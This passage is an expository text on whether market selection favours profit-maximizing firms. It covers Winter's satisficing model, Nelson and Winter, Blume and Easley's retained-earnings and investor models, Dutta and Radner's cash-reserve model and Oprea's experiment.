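### Firms that stop searching when things go well

The rules in Winter's early models had little to do with how businesses really work. Winter later said he had picked them mostly because they were convenient for analyzing the industry as a whole. Meanwhile, a group at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, including Richard Cyert, James March and Herbert Simon, was studying how companies make decisions. They found that large firms set their inputs, output and prices through standard operating procedures, local bargaining and general policies, rather than by comparing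 the alternatives each time.

Winter reviewed Cyert and March's 1963 book for the *American Economic Review* and noticed that they had a realistic account of the firm but did little to show what it meant for markets, while his own model of the market had unrealistic firms. He suggested combining the two.

Winter (1971), in *Satisficing, Selection, and the Innovating Remnant*, used the assumption, associated with Simon, that a firm keeps its present way of acting while results are good enough and searches for another only when they are not. He proved that an industry containing such satisficing firms can end up in competitive equilibrium, even though satisficing is far from choosing the best of all feasible actions.

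Suppose the same industry starts from a worse position. Demand is back at its original level, so the price is 3 − Q/50. Every firm uses an old method that costs 1.0 to run and another 0.2 for the machine. A better method with a running cost of 0.8 is possible, but nobody has found it. The industry makes 90 units and sells them at 1.2, so every firm breaks even.

If firms are satisfied with breaking even, the industry stays there. They don't search for a better method, and they don't expand because they make no profit. This is a selection equilibrium, but it isn't a competitive equilibrium of firms that could use the better method, because those firms would make 100 units and sell them at 1.0.

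Some firms must keep searching for better methods even when nothing seems wrong. Winter called these firms the innovating remnant. Suppose one of them finds the better method and uses its profits to buy five more machines. Output rises to 95, and the price falls to 1.1. The discoverer now makes 0.1 on each unit from the new method, while firms with the old method lose 0.1. No longer satisfied, those firms start searching, and they either find the better method or shrink. The discoverer and any firms that have caught up keep expanding until output reaches 100 and the price falls to 1.0, where only firms with the better method can break even.

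Only a few firms have to search for better methods without being forced to. The others can be as complacent as they like, because the success of these few eventually causes complacent firms to lose money. Once the industry has reached the competitive outcome, further searching changes nothing because there is no better method left to find.

The proof shows where the industry ends up given enough time, but getting there may take very long, and buyers pay 20% too much in the meantime. Suppose ten firms keep searching, and each has a 1% chance of finding the better method in any year. The chance that at least one of them finds it is about 63% within ten years and 99% within fifty. If only one firm keeps searching, the chances are about 10% and 39%.

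The theorem also requires that all firms can find the same methods, that input prices stay fixed, and that a method works equally well in a small firm and a large one. Demand must not change while selection takes place. Under these assumptions, the same method is best for every firm, however large it grows.

Search is a further problem if it costs money. In an industry where every firm breaks even, a firm that spends anything on looking for better methods makes a loss until it finds one. If its rivals copy the discovery quickly, it may never recover the money. Selection could therefore remove the firms that the theorem depends on. New firms could introduce better methods instead, since a potential entrant may have a new method in mind and no reason to be satisfied with the old one. The theorem's conclusion would then depend on how often such entrants appear and whether they can pay for their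 first machine.

Winter's 1971 paper ends by discussing competition through innovation, as described by the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter, in which the best method keeps changing. If firms discover better methods faster than the industry can adopt them, the industry keeps moving toward an equilibrium that changes before it gets there. Winter later wrote that models of this kind plainly describe the world much better than static equilibrium models.

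### How an industry responds when conditions change

The theorem describes an industry in equilibrium. But economists mostly want the theory of the firm for predicting what happens when a wage, a tax or the price of fuel changes. Nelson and Winter (1982), in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, tried to make such predictions without assuming that firms maximize profit. In their theory, firms are motivated by profit, but at any given time they have only certain capabilities and decision rules, and they search for better ones.

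Chapter 6 of Nelson and Winter's book deals with selection equilibrium and chapter 7 with changed market conditions. They divide an industry's response to changed conditions into three effects: firms respond under the rules they already have, firms with different rules grow or shrink, and some firms find new rules. Alchian's argument about wages covers only the second effect, because it relies on different firms growing and shrinking.

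Suppose that hand workshops and mechanized workshops each make half the tables, and the wage rises from 10 to 15.

| What happens | Average hours of labor per table |
|---|---|
| Before the wage rises | 3.00 |
| Hand workshops follow an old rule of buying ready-cut legs when wages are high, which saves 0.2 hours a table | 2.90 |
| Mechanized workshops expand until they make three-quarters of the tables | 2.45 |
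| Some hand workshops find a method that takes 2.5 hours, and a tenth of all tables come from it | 2.32 |

Search tends to save labor even if owners come across new methods at random, because they judge each method by what it would cost at the current wage. Suppose the method that takes 2.5 hours also needs 30 of other inputs. At a wage of 10, a table made this way costs 55. Hand workshops were already paying only 50, so an owner who came across the method would have ignored it. At a wage of 15, the table costs 67.5, which is less than the 70 it would cost to carry on as before. The owner can see that this method is an improvement without having compared every possible method.

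All three effects go in the direction that the standard theory predicts, though nobody has maximized anything. This strengthens Alchian's prediction claim, but it doesn't give the standard theory's exact numbers or ensure that the direction is always right. When the rent rises, the full-cost workshop raises its price, although a maximizer would leave it unchanged. In the slump, steady firms don't cut output at all. In such cases the first effect is wrong or missing, and the growth of other firms and the search for new rules could take a long time to make up for it.

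How long adjustment takes is therefore an empirical question. The first effect can happen within days, since an owner only has to look up the new wage. Growth takes as long as building workshops does, and search may take longer. So a prediction based on maximization might be quite wrong about the first year after a tax change and fairly accurate about the tenth.

### What counts as maximizing

Hodgson extended Winter's critique by asking what rational or maximizing behavior means in an evolutionary setting, and argued that the answer is not obvious. The examples so far have treated it as obvious. For the workshop with no machine, maximizing meant making seven tables, but whether seven is the right number depends on what counts as a cost and what else the owner could have done.

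Suppose the workshop's owner can't work out the best price and would have to pay an accountant 15 a week to do it. The workshop would make 190 minus 15, or 175, with the accountant, and 180 with the rule of average cost plus a third. Once the cost of deciding is counted, the rule of thumb is more profitable than the calculation, and one could say that the owner who follows it is the real maximizer.

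That would rescue the claim that selection favors maximizers, but make it much less useful. Economists wanted the claim so they could conclude that firms set marginal revenue equal to marginal cost, and this firm doesn't. If "maximizing" means doing whatever is most profitable once every cost of deciding is included, an economist has to know those costs before predicting anything. There is also a regress, because the owner would have to pay someone to work out whether the accountant was worth paying.

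Time causes a similar problem. A firm in the innovating remnant that spends 20 a week searching earns less this year than a firm that doesn't. Whether it is maximizing depends on its chance of finding something, how long it would stay ahead, and how much its owner cares about the distant future. Possibly nobody knows the first two.

Whether a firm maximizes profit also depends on which actions are feasible for it. Textbooks give each firm a list of possible production methods to choose from. Winter came to think that this was the deepest problem with the standard theory, more serious than its assumptions about motives. What a firm can do depends on what its people have learned, and this changes as they search. If a firm can only use methods it knows, the best feasible action for the workshop that had never heard of the better method was to keep using the old one. The firms charging 1.2 were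 then maximizing profit all along, but we can't infer from this that the industry is efficient, and that inference is one of the main reasons for wanting to believe that firms maximize profit.

### Is approximate maximization enough?

A defender of the standard theory can accept all five conditions and reply that economists never needed them to hold exactly. Friedman claimed only that, in a wide range of circumstances, firms behave as if they maximized profits. The survivors need only be close enough to profit maximizers for the theory to predict well.

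This reply is strongest where competition is intense and many firms already know the best method. In the industry where the price is 1.0, a firm whose costs are 5% too high loses money on every unit. It might last a few years, but it can't expand and will have trouble replacing its machines. We may learn little from selection about how the survivors would handle a slump that has never happened, but selection does press them to keep ordinary costs down. The economist Oliver Williamson made a similarly modest claim, that competition sorts more efficient ways of organizing business from less efficient ones. He found this plausible over five to ten years, rather than in the very near term, and agreed that the argument would benefit from a better theory of selection.

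Paul Krugman offered a different defense of the standard approach in a 1996 talk, which Tokumaru discusses. He called maximization and equilibrium useful fictions that help economists organize their thinking, and pointed out that evolutionary biologists use them too. Biologists often ask what the best design for an animal would be without tracing how it evolved. On this view, showing that the process might not reach the optimum is not an objection to the approach. Tokumaru answers that simulations such as Witt's give different results depending on how selection works, so an economist who leaves out the process can get the outcome wrong.

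Firms that earn close to the maximum profit can still differ a lot in what they do. The workshop's profit falls short of its maximum by 10(q − 7)², where q is the number of tables it makes. Making six or eight tables instead of seven costs it only 10 a week, or about 5% of its profit. But a workshop that makes eight produces a third more than one that makes six, and needs a third more wood and labor. So strong evidence that surviving firms earn nearly the maximum profit would still be weak evidence about their output. It would be even weaker evidence about how they would respond to a change, as in the case of the workshop that raises its price when its rent rises.

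Whether assuming maximization is accurate enough also depends on what an economist wants to know. In the slump with only steady firms, the price is 0.7 instead of the 0.8 that maximization implies, which is a large error for anyone forecasting prices. But most of what the firms lose by selling too cheaply goes to their customers. The waste comes from the five extra units, which cost 4 to produce and are worth about 3.75 to their buyers, so an economist who only wanted to measure the industry's waste could assume maximization and be off by about 0.25.

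Winter didn't think economists should stop using the assumption. He compared it to the formula for bodies falling in a vacuum, an example Friedman had also used. The formula can be a good engineering approximation in a particular setting and still be a poor theory in general. He wrote that a good theory of the firm "would illuminate when profit maximization is a reasonable working ...". The five conditions are a start on such a theory. They suggest that the assumption is safest for old industries with many firms, cheap expansion and circumstances that have recurred many times, such as farmers responding to the price of wheat. They also suggest that it is much less safe for a new industry, or for predicting how an old one will respond to something that has never happened to it.

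The argument has rarely been used this carefully. Winter's *Competition and Selection* (1987) called it an informal "crutch" for theories based on optimization and equilibrium, and Winter thought many economists knew it only from Friedman's essay. Someone who uses selection as a reason not to study how firms behave is unlikely to check whether the conditions for it hold.

Friedman would have pointed to the standard theory's record of successful predictions. Winter responded that many of these successes don't favor it over the alternatives. He agreed that there are few hundred-dollar bills on the sidewalk, because people pick them up, but any theory in which people like money predicts this. Downward-sloping demand curves don't favor the standard theory either, since Becker showed that households that spend at random also produce them. The useful tests are cases where the theories make different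 predictions, such as the price in the first slump after a long calm.

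## How profits turn into growth, and whether growth removes the other firms

One of Winter's conditions was that profitable firms expand. Even if they do, and no firm changes its rule, the more profitable firms may take a very long time to displace the others.

### How long a takeover takes

Suppose a group of firms has 1% of a market and grows faster than the rest by g a year. After t years, the ratio of its share to everyone else's has grown by a factor of e^(gt). To reach a 99% share, the ratio must rise from 1/99 to 99, a 9,801-fold increase. The natural logarithm of 9,801 is 9.19, so this takes 9.19/g years.

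| Growth gap per year | From 1% to 10% | From 1% to 50% | From 1% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 240 years | 460 years | 919 years |
| 2 percentage points | 120 years | 230 years | 460 years |
| 5 percentage points | 48 years | 92 years | 184 years |
| 10 percentage points | 24 years | 46 years | 92 years |

A gap of ten points is large. In the industry where each machine costs 0.8 a year to run, suppose a machine costs 2 to buy and a few firms find a way to run theirs for 0.76. They save 0.04 a year on each machine, or 2% of its purchase price. If they spend all of that on new machines, they grow two points faster than their rivals, or one point faster if their owners take half of it as income. So firms with a 5% advantage in running costs could take 460 to 919 years to grow from 1% of the market to 99%. A fall in the price of the product lowers both groups' profit per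 machine by the same amount, and therefore doesn't speed this up unless it makes the higher-cost firms close.

The gap also depends on how strongly firms respond to an advantage. Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2020), in *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity*, found that American businesses' employment has become less responsive to their productivity in recent decades. If the response halves, all the times in the table double.

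The table also assumes that the same firms stay ahead. If a group with 1% of the market grows ten points faster for ten years and then loses its advantage, it ends up with only 2.7%. In *Productivity Losses from Financial Frictions*, Moll (2014) studied how the persistence of productivity differences matters when producers can borrow only against collateral. In his model, when the differences last, the more productive producers can eventually save enough to pay for their own expansion. Little productivity is then lost in the long run, but the economy takes a long time to reach that point.

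### Growth from retained earnings

The arithmetic assumes the growth gap. In *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, Blume and Easley (2002) derived the gap from how firms' owners choose to use their money, and let prices change as firms grow.

In their model, workers supply inputs such as labor and spend everything they earn each year. Each capitalist owns one firm. A firm buys inputs this year and sells the resulting goods next year. It must pay for the inputs out of past revenue, because nobody can lend to it or buy a stake in it. Each year the owner divides the revenue between personal consumption and inputs for next year's goods. Firms produce under constant returns to scale, so doubling the inputs doubles the output. This removes Winter's worry that the workshop that is best at making seven tables a week might be the worst at making seventy.

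In Blume and Easley's model, each firm has a decision rule for turning its budget into a production plan. A firm maximizes profit if its rule gets the most revenue from any given budget. The owner separately decides how much to reinvest, correctly foreseeing prices and the firm's own returns. The owner of a badly run firm therefore plans saving with correct foresight but keeps a bad production rule. This combination is odd, but it lets them study selection among rules without also modeling mistakes about saving.

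Two numbers determine how fast a firm grows. One is R, the revenue that one more unit of money spent on inputs brings in next year. The other is the owner's patience, β, which is the weight the owner gives to enjoyment next year relative to the same enjoyment now. In the simplest case, where the owner's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption, the owner always reinvests a fraction β of revenue, so the firm's budget is multiplied by βR each year.

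The general theorem compares two firms, h and k. Firm k's share of all retained earnings goes to zero, as does its owner's consumption, if the running product

(β_k R_k)/(β_h R_h), multiplied together over all years so far,

goes to zero. With logarithmic satisfaction this is obvious, because the product tracks the size of firm k relative to firm h. The proof for other kinds of owner relies on how people save. An owner who gives up one unit of spending this year gets R units next year, so an owner who has chosen well satisfies

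u′(consumption this year) = βR × u′(consumption next year),

where u′ is the extra satisfaction from one more unit of spending. Writing this condition for both owners, dividing one by the other and chaining the years together gives

u′_h / u′_k = a constant × the running product.

If the product goes to zero, the left side must too. But u′_h can't go to zero, because the economy's limited output caps what h's owner can consume. So u′_k must go to infinity, which happens only if k's owner consumes almost nothing. An owner consuming that little wouldn't keep a sizeable firm, because spending some of its money would make the owner much better off. The result holds whatever the owners' attitudes to consumption are otherwise, provided that their marginal utility rises without limit as consumption approaches zero.

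### Patience against profit

The theorem does not mention profit maximization. A maximizer has a high R, but a low β can cancel it out.

Suppose a workshop with a mediocre rule earns R = 1.05 and its owner has β = 0.98, while a profit-maximizing rival earns R = 1.08 and its owner has β = 0.94. With logarithmic satisfaction, each owner reinvests a fraction β of revenue. If each workshop spends 100 on inputs, the first earns 105 in revenue and its owner reinvests 102.9, while the maximizer earns 108 and its owner reinvests 101.52. The maximizer shrinks relative to the other workshop by about 1.3% a year. If they start at the same size, the maximizer has 21% of their combined business after a century, and its share keeps falling. Its owner would need a β above about 0.953 to prevent this.

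If both workshops make the same product from the same inputs, price changes do not keep the maximizer in the market. As the patient owner's workshop expands, the price falls and cuts both returns in the same proportion. The price stops falling when the patient owner's return is 1/0.98, or about 1.020, which is just enough to keep that workshop at a constant size. The maximizer then earns about 1.050 but still shrinks because its owner spends too much of the money, so the more profitable firm gradually disappears.

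If the owners are equally patient, β cancels out and only returns matter. Blume and Easley prove that a non-maximizing firm then vanishes if, with the same budget, it never does better than a maximizing rival and infinitely often does worse by at least some fixed percentage. They also need to assume that the non-maximizer does not earn increasing returns on extra investment. This is because R is the return on the last unit of money reinvested, and a firm can have a poor average return but a good marginal one.

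The words "infinitely often" matter because a firm whose rule fails only in slumps, like the steady firms described earlier, can survive if slumps stop happening.

A firm that is the only producer of some good can also survive whatever rule it follows. If it shrinks, its good becomes scarcer, and in this model the price rises without limit as the good runs out, which raises the firm's return. So selection can remove a wasteful firm only if rivals can make the same good.

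### A market that never settles

From here on, Blume and Easley assume the conditions the selection argument depends on. All owners are equally patient, and for each technology, at least one firm using it maximizes profit. They then ask whether the market ends up in competitive equilibrium, as economists who rely on the argument usually assume.

Market selection leads to a competitive equilibrium if the market settles down. Suppose consumption, production and each firm's share of spending on inputs have stopped changing, and every technology is in use. Each firm's return must then be just enough to keep it the same size, and no firm could do better by making something else. Blume and Easley prove that this state is a competitive equilibrium. They prove the same for states where some technologies have dropped out, as long as the market returns to the state after a small disturbance.

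But the market may never settle, as one of their examples shows. The economy has 100 days of labor a year and two goods, x and y, which could be tables and chairs. From one day of labor, the table firm makes 1 table and 0.1 chairs, while the chair firm makes 1 chair and 0.001 tables. Each firm can use only its own technology, so both are maximizing profit with what they have.

A number r measures how willing buyers are to substitute tables for chairs. When r is close to 1, buyers treat the two as nearly interchangeable, and the more negative r is, the more they want them in fixed proportions. At r = −2, a table's price in chairs equals the cube of the number of chairs made per table. All owners reinvest the same fraction of their revenue, so each firm's share of this year's revenue equals its share of next year's labor.

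Suppose the two firms start with 50 days of labor each. They make 50 tables and 55 chairs, so a table sells for 1.1³, or about 1.33, chairs. The table firm's output is worth about 71 chairs and the chair firm's about 50. The table firm therefore earns 59% of the revenue and hires 59 days of labor the next year. Repeating this calculation gives the figures for later years.

| Year | Days of labor hired by the table firm | Tables | Chairs | Price of a table, in chairs |
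|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 55 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 59 | 59 | 47 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 47 | 47 | 58 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 64 | 64 | 43 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 41 | 41 | 63 | 3.55 |
| 6 | 72 | 72 | 35 | 0.12 |
| 7 | 36 | 36 | 68 | 6.71 |
| 8 | 79 | 79 | 29 | 0.05 |

In competitive equilibrium the table firm would hire about 54 days of labor every year, and a table would cost 0.90 chairs. The market starts close to this equilibrium and moves away from it. When tables are scarce, the table firm earns so much that it overproduces the next year. The price of tables then collapses, and the chair firm becomes the more profitable one. After year 7 the table firm alternates indefinitely between about 36 and 79 days of labor. Compared with the competitive equilibrium, buyers are as badly off as if they had lost 15% of both goods in one year and 27% in the next.

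The owners know all this is coming. The table firm's owner still puts money into making tables despite the glut in year 8, because the firm is the owner's only way to carry wealth into the next year.

Every firm in this market maximizes profit and survives, so the maximizer claim is true here, but the equilibrium claim is false. Koopmans had suspected that the process and the equilibrium might not match. They don't match here because which of the two firms earns more depends on which was larger the year before, the kind of unstable ranking Winter worried about.

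Blume and Easley find that this market settles if r is above −1.49. When r is between −1.49 and −2.22, the market alternates between two states, and when r is between −2.22 and −2.44, it cycles through four. As r falls further, the cycles keep doubling in length until the movement becomes chaotic.

These are demanding values. At r = −1.49, a 10% rise in the relative price of tables cuts the number of tables people buy per chair by only about 4%. Tables from two neighboring workshops are far better substitutes than that. Broad categories such as food and housing may not be, so the trouble can arise there even if competition within each industry works well. The model also makes firms more volatile than real firms, because each firm spends its whole capital on inputs every year and can double in size or lose half its business in one season. Blume and Easley acknowledge that one could model growth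 through durable machines instead. That would probably dampen the swings, since a firm whose machines last ten years can't lose most of its capacity in one bad year.

### When the wasteful firms win

In a market with only those two firms, the economy wastes no labor, and its only problem is making the wrong mix of goods. Production itself can become inefficient when there are more firms.

Suppose a third firm joins the cycle of 36 and 79 days. From a day of labor it makes 0.3 tables and 0.7 chairs. This is wasteful, because the table and chair firms could make 0.3 tables and 0.73 chairs by splitting the day between them. If the newcomer starts very small, its share of labor shrinks by 12% in a year when tables are expensive and grows by a factor of 2.2 in a year when chairs are. Its share therefore nearly doubles every two years, while each specialist's share returns to where it started.

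The newcomer gains because it makes some of both goods, so it has some to sell whichever one is scarce. Avoiding very bad years helps its long-run growth more than being the best producer of either good would. As it grows, its output also changes prices.

Blume and Easley simulate a similar economy with two specialists and two wasteful firms. The wasteful firms die out when r is above −1.778. Below that, one of them survives. From −7.64 downward, both specialists disappear and only the wasteful firms remain. If an entrepreneur then discovers the table specialist's efficient method and enters, the entrepreneur loses everything, even starting with a third of all the capital in the economy. Alchian warned that the best action might not be among those tried, but here it fails even when a firm tries it.

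This doesn't contradict the theorem about equally patient owners, which applies when one firm does at least as well as another every year. Neither specialist does that against a wasteful firm that makes both goods. Together they could, but only if somebody moved money from the table firm to the chair firm at the right time. If they merged, the owner would do this, and the wasteful firms would vanish.

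Values as low as −7.64 are extreme, so this result is better evidence of a limitation of retained earnings than of what happens in ordinary industries. Retained earnings direct money to the firm that did well last year rather than to the firm that will need it next year.

### Outside investors

Real firms also raise money by borrowing and selling shares. Friedman mentioned outside money only as a way a badly run business might stay open, but it could also help selection by letting good firms grow faster than their own profits allow. A good firm that grows 10 percentage points a year faster than its rivals needs 46 years to go from 1% of a market to half of it, but with enough outside money it could get there in a few years.

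Blume and Easley add lending and let capitalists invest in any firm. If every investor correctly foresees prices and returns, the economy is in competitive equilibrium from the start. Nobody invests in making tables before a glut, so the cycles never begin. Non-maximizing firms get no investment and never operate.

This does not vindicate the selection argument, because no selection happens. Investors know about a firm's mistakes before it opens, so no firm shrinks because of them. Assuming such investors means assuming that someone in the economy already knows which firms maximize profit, and the selection argument was meant to make assumptions like that unnecessary.

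If investors disagree, a badly run firm can find backers, and whether it lasts depends on whether the backers keep their money. Selection then acts on investors rather than on firms. To illustrate, Blume and Easley add a wasteful firm to the tables and chairs economy. It makes 20% less of everything than the chair firm from the same labor. They set r at −3 and assume two capitalists:

- The "rational" capitalist always forecasts the prices of the competitive equilibrium, under which tables and chairs earn the same return. This capitalist therefore doesn't care how to divide money between the two efficient firms, and follows a rule that depends only on wealth.
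- The mistaken capitalist always puts 87.5% of savings into tables and 12.5% into the wasteful firm.

Suppose the rational capitalist has 90% of the wealth. The rule puts 24% of this capitalist's money into tables. Including the mistaken capitalist's money, only 30% of investment goes into tables, compared with 53% in competitive equilibrium. Tables become very expensive, and the mistaken capitalist, who is mostly invested in them, goes from 10% of the wealth to 27% in one year.

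The rational capitalist eventually owns everything only if they start with more than about 99.94% of the wealth. Otherwise, the mistaken capitalist ends up with a share that varies between about 29% and 62%. An eighth of that share goes to the wasteful firm, which gets between 4% and 8% of all investment each year. The mistaken capitalist's profits on tables pay for the losses on the wasteful firm, so the firm never has to cover its own costs.

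This example shows what can happen, but it is rather contrived. Blume and Easley chose the rational capitalist's rule themselves, and they note that similar rules can lead to a market that does reach equilibrium. The capitalist's forecasts would also be right if everyone else's were, but they fail every year, and it seems strange to call an investor rational who never revises them.

Blume and Easley consider an investor who forecasts correctly whatever other people do. In the case they work through, this investor gradually takes all the wealth from someone who backs only non-maximizing firms, and those firms vanish. But the investor must anticipate every odd thing other investors do. If another investor moves all their money from one industry to another every thirteenth year, the rational investor has to move just enough money the other way in the same year. Blume and Easley think assuming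 such an investor "begs the question" of where the investor came from.

Accurate forecasts may not be enough to ensure survival. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (Yan 2008) found that an investor's survival also depends on patience and attitude to risk. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley 2007), which reviews the authors' own and others' work, concludes that much depends on whether markets are complete, which roughly means that people can trade in advance on every possible outcome. It describes the link between market structure and what markets select for as poorly understood. *Are inefficient entrepreneurs driven out of the market?* (Beker 2004) showed that without complete markets, entrepreneurs with efficient technologies can lose out to those with inefficient ones, even when other things are equal.

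### What a defender of the argument can keep

Market selection does eventually remove firms that waste money when the competing firms make the same goods by the same methods, have equally patient owners and grow out of their own profits. The market in the tables and chairs example also settles if the goods are reasonably close substitutes, and the textbook equilibrium describes it correctly whenever it does. If an industry's prices and market shares have been steady for decades, an economist studying it need not worry much about endless cycles.

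Luo provides the best theoretical support for the equilibrium claim. *Evolution and Market Competition* (Luo 1995) models firms that pick their output at random, enter without any motive and leave only when their wealth becomes negative. The industry still converges to perfect competition as firms become tiny relative to the market, the cost of entry becomes small and enough time passes. *Natural Selection, Irrationality and Monopolistic Competition* (Luo 2009) extends this to firms with different products and costs. There, some profit-maximizing firms also disappear, because others have better technology or more favorable demand.

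A firm in Luo's model produces the same amount every year until it runs out of money, so no successful firm can overshoot as the table firm does. Newcomers keep arriving, and as those that can cover their costs accumulate, prices fall until only the best can stay. The model guarantees the variety that Alchian and Winter worried about, because every newcomer has some chance of being nearly ideal. But it may take a long time for ideal firms to fill the market. If there is room for 100 of them and one newcomer in 1,000 is close to ideal, filling the market takes around 100,000 newcomers, and they must keep entering even though almost all of them fail.

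Evidence on how much slow growth lowers productivity is also fairly favorable to the selection argument. Midrigan and Xu fitted a model to data on individual plants and found that efficient plants quickly save enough to stop needing lenders. In the model, even with no outside finance, misallocated capital lowers productivity by at most 5–7%. That loss is not trivial, but it is far smaller than if the least efficient firms dominated the economy. They note that other settings of the model give much larger losses, but that those settings don't match how plants' output and returns behave.

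Competition can also drive profits down to zero, as the textbook predicts, without ensuring that the most efficient firms survive. In Beker (2008), *Retained earnings dynamic, internal promotions and Walrasian equilibrium*, firms grow from retained earnings and profits fall to zero. But workers accept lower starting pay at a firm where they expect promotion, and a firm that grows can promote more people. Workers' expectations can therefore make an inefficient firm cheaper to run, and it may displace an efficient one.

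The defender could also object that firms learn. Blume and Easley leave learning out to isolate selection, and reply that it wouldn't help, because the table and chair firms already maximize profit and still fail to coordinate. Their reply is convincing if learning only means using a given technology better. If the table firm could also learn to make chairs as well as the chair firm does, it would switch whenever chairs looked more profitable, and the cycle would disappear. Whether selection leads to equilibrium then depends on how easily firms can learn to make each other's products.

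## Why maximizing expected profit can shorten a firm's life

The owners in Blume and Easley's economy of tables and chairs know next year's prices. Alchian started from the opposite case, in which nobody knows how an action will turn out. Under that uncertainty, a firm that makes money on average can still close after a run of bad years. It can protect itself by keeping cash, but that leaves less to pay its owners.

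Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, found that this trade-off can reverse the selection argument. In their model, every firm that maximizes expected profit eventually closes, while many other firms have a chance of lasting forever.

### A firm with a cash reserve

Suppose a firm earns 1 a year on average, with a standard deviation of 3, so it makes a loss in about 37% of years. It starts with a cash reserve of 10, adds its profits to the reserve, covers its losses from it, and closes if the reserve runs out.

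If the firm never pays its owners anything, the chance that it ever closes is

exp(−2μx/σ²),

where μ is average earnings, σ is their standard deviation and x is the starting reserve. Here that is exp(−20/9), or about 11%. With a starting reserve of 20 it would be about 1%.

A firm can't lose 20 without first losing 10 and then another 10. The chance of eventually closing with a reserve of 20 is therefore the square of the chance with 10, and in general the chance with a reserve of x has the form exp(−cx). Over a short time, average earnings lower this chance at a proportional rate of cμ. Fluctuations raise it at a proportional rate of c²σ²/2, because a loss raises the chance by more than an equal gain lowers it. The two effects must cancel, since today's chance of eventually closing is the average of what it might be tomorrow. So c = 2μ/σ², which gives the formula.

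The formula assumes that a bad year doesn't make another bad year more likely. If bad years come in clusters, firms close more often.

### Why the profit maximizer closes

A firm that never pays its owners is no use to them, so Dutta and Radner define profit as the expected total of all payments to owners, discounted at the interest rate. If profit meant earnings, a profit-maximizing firm would never pay a dividend, because every payment brings it closer to closing. Dutta and Radner point out that Nelson and Winter's model used earnings, and that selection in that model would favor fully rational maximizers.

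Suppose the interest rate is 5%. The firm can pay out a unit of cash now, which is worth 1 to the owners, or keep it to protect later dividends. When the reserve is almost empty, one more unit adds about 3.8 to the value of expected dividends, because it may keep the firm open. At a reserve of 10 it adds 1.03, and at 12 it adds exactly 1. Above 12, an extra unit protects against losses too unlikely or distant to justify delaying the payout.

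The best plan is to pay nothing while the reserve is below 12 and to pay out everything above 12 at once. Dutta and Radner prove that the best plan always has this form. The ceiling is

b = 2 ln(λ/θ)/(λ + θ),

where θ and −λ are the two solutions for z of σ²z²/2 + μz − r = 0, and r is the interest rate. In the example θ is 0.042 and λ is 0.264, which gives a ceiling of 12.0. Abel and Panageas (2020), in *Precautionary Saving in a Financially-Constrained Firm*, similarly derive a target level of cash for a firm that cannot raise outside funds.

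The ceiling also guarantees that the firm eventually closes. Its reserve never exceeds 12, so a long enough run of losses can always empty it. In this example, after the first few years, about a fifth of the remaining firms close each decade. About 12% are still open after a century and 1.3% after two. Firms without a ceiling may never close, because their reserves tend to grow and each addition makes closure less likely.

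The table compares different ceilings for a firm that starts with 10. With a ceiling of 6, it pays out 4 immediately.

| Most cash the firm will hold | Expected life | Present value of expected dividends |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7 years | 14.0 |
| 12 | 48 years | 18.0 |
| 20 | 330 years | 14.7 |
| 30 | 3,100 years | 9.8 |

Holding up to 20 costs the owners 18% of the value of their dividends, and the firm lasts about seven times as long.

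Dutta and Radner also let firms choose how risky their business is. A profit-maximizing firm with almost no cash chooses the highest ratio of average earnings to variance, just as a firm that cared only about survival would. Near its cash ceiling, it chooses the highest average earnings, however risky they are. Even with this choice of risk, the firm closes in finite time.

### Who is left among the old firms

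A more cautious firm might pay its owners a steady 0.8 a year for as long as it stays open. Its reserve would then grow by 0.2 a year on average, so the same formula, with 0.2 in place of μ, gives it a 36% chance of surviving forever. Its expected dividends are worth 11.6 today, compared with 18 for the maximizer.

Whether the cautious founder's firm can open depends on the market for capital. Suppose that starting a firm costs 1 on top of the reserve of 10, so investors must put in 11. If founders with the most productive businesses need more money than investors have, they bid against each other until investors receive the whole 18, so nobody funds the cautious founder. In this case, competition for capital enforces profit maximization, although every funded firm will eventually close.

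Dutta and Radner think it is more realistic to assume that firms differ in productivity and that there are too few of the most productive ones to absorb all the money. Investors then accept a lower return, and founders of better firms can do as they like with any return above that. If investors only need dividends worth the 11 they put in, they will fund the cautious firm too.

To work out which firms are left after a long time, Dutta and Radner assume that an identical group of would-be firms appears at regular intervals, with the same supply of new capital each time. If ten firms start each year, nine maximizers and one cautious firm, the number of maximizers levels off at about 9 × 48, or 430, because closures eventually match openings. The number of cautious firms keeps rising by about 0.36 a year, so the maximizers' share of all firms goes to zero.

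But it takes about 1,100 years for the cautious firms to become the majority. They become the majority of old firms much sooner. About 39% of the cautious firms reach age 200, compared with 1.3% of the maximizers, so they make up more than three-quarters of 200-year-old firms even though they were only a tenth of those that started.

The assumption about new capital is important because maximizers pay their owners more, and if the owners put those dividends into new maximizing firms, the funds available to maximizers would grow. Dutta and Radner mention a model by Dutta and Sundaram in which firms that aim to survive come to outnumber profit maximizers, but the few remaining maximizers hold most of the wealth.

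### Rescues and takeovers

The model also needs a reason for investors to let a good firm close. In the example, a firm with no cash is worth 20 once it receives 12 in new cash, so investors would rescue it unless fees and other expenses came to more than 8, which is a lot given that starting the firm cost only 1. Dutta and Radner reply that the cost of a rescue may rise each time a firm gets into trouble, until closing it is cheaper. They also note that investors may not be able to tell bad luck from bad management. Dismissing managers after large enough losses can then be a good incentive scheme, and those who maximize expected profit would be the ones dismissed.

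Takeovers are a bigger problem for the cautious firm. Once its reserve reaches 40, its expected future dividends are worth only about 16, because it keeps paying just 0.8 a year. Someone could buy it for 20, take out 28 in cash on the first day and still own a firm worth 20. Dutta and Radner accept that the threat of takeovers may limit hoarding, but argue that it won't eliminate it if takeovers are expensive. Takeover costs would have to be very high to protect this firm. Their result is therefore most convincing for firms whose founders keep control.

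### Do people hold back too much cash?

The model requires some founders to choose survival over profit. Oprea (2014), in *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment*, tested whether people do. Subjects managed a cash account that moved up or down at random five times a second, slightly more often up than down. They set a ceiling on the account and received any cash above it. If the account reached zero, it stayed there until the period ended. Each period ended at a random moment, and subjects lost any cash still in the account.

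Subjects moved decisively toward the most profitable ceiling when it also gave the account a good chance of surviving, but they kept holding too much cash when that ceiling often led to bankruptcy. Changing the feedback, parameters and framing did not eliminate this tendency to hold too much cash.

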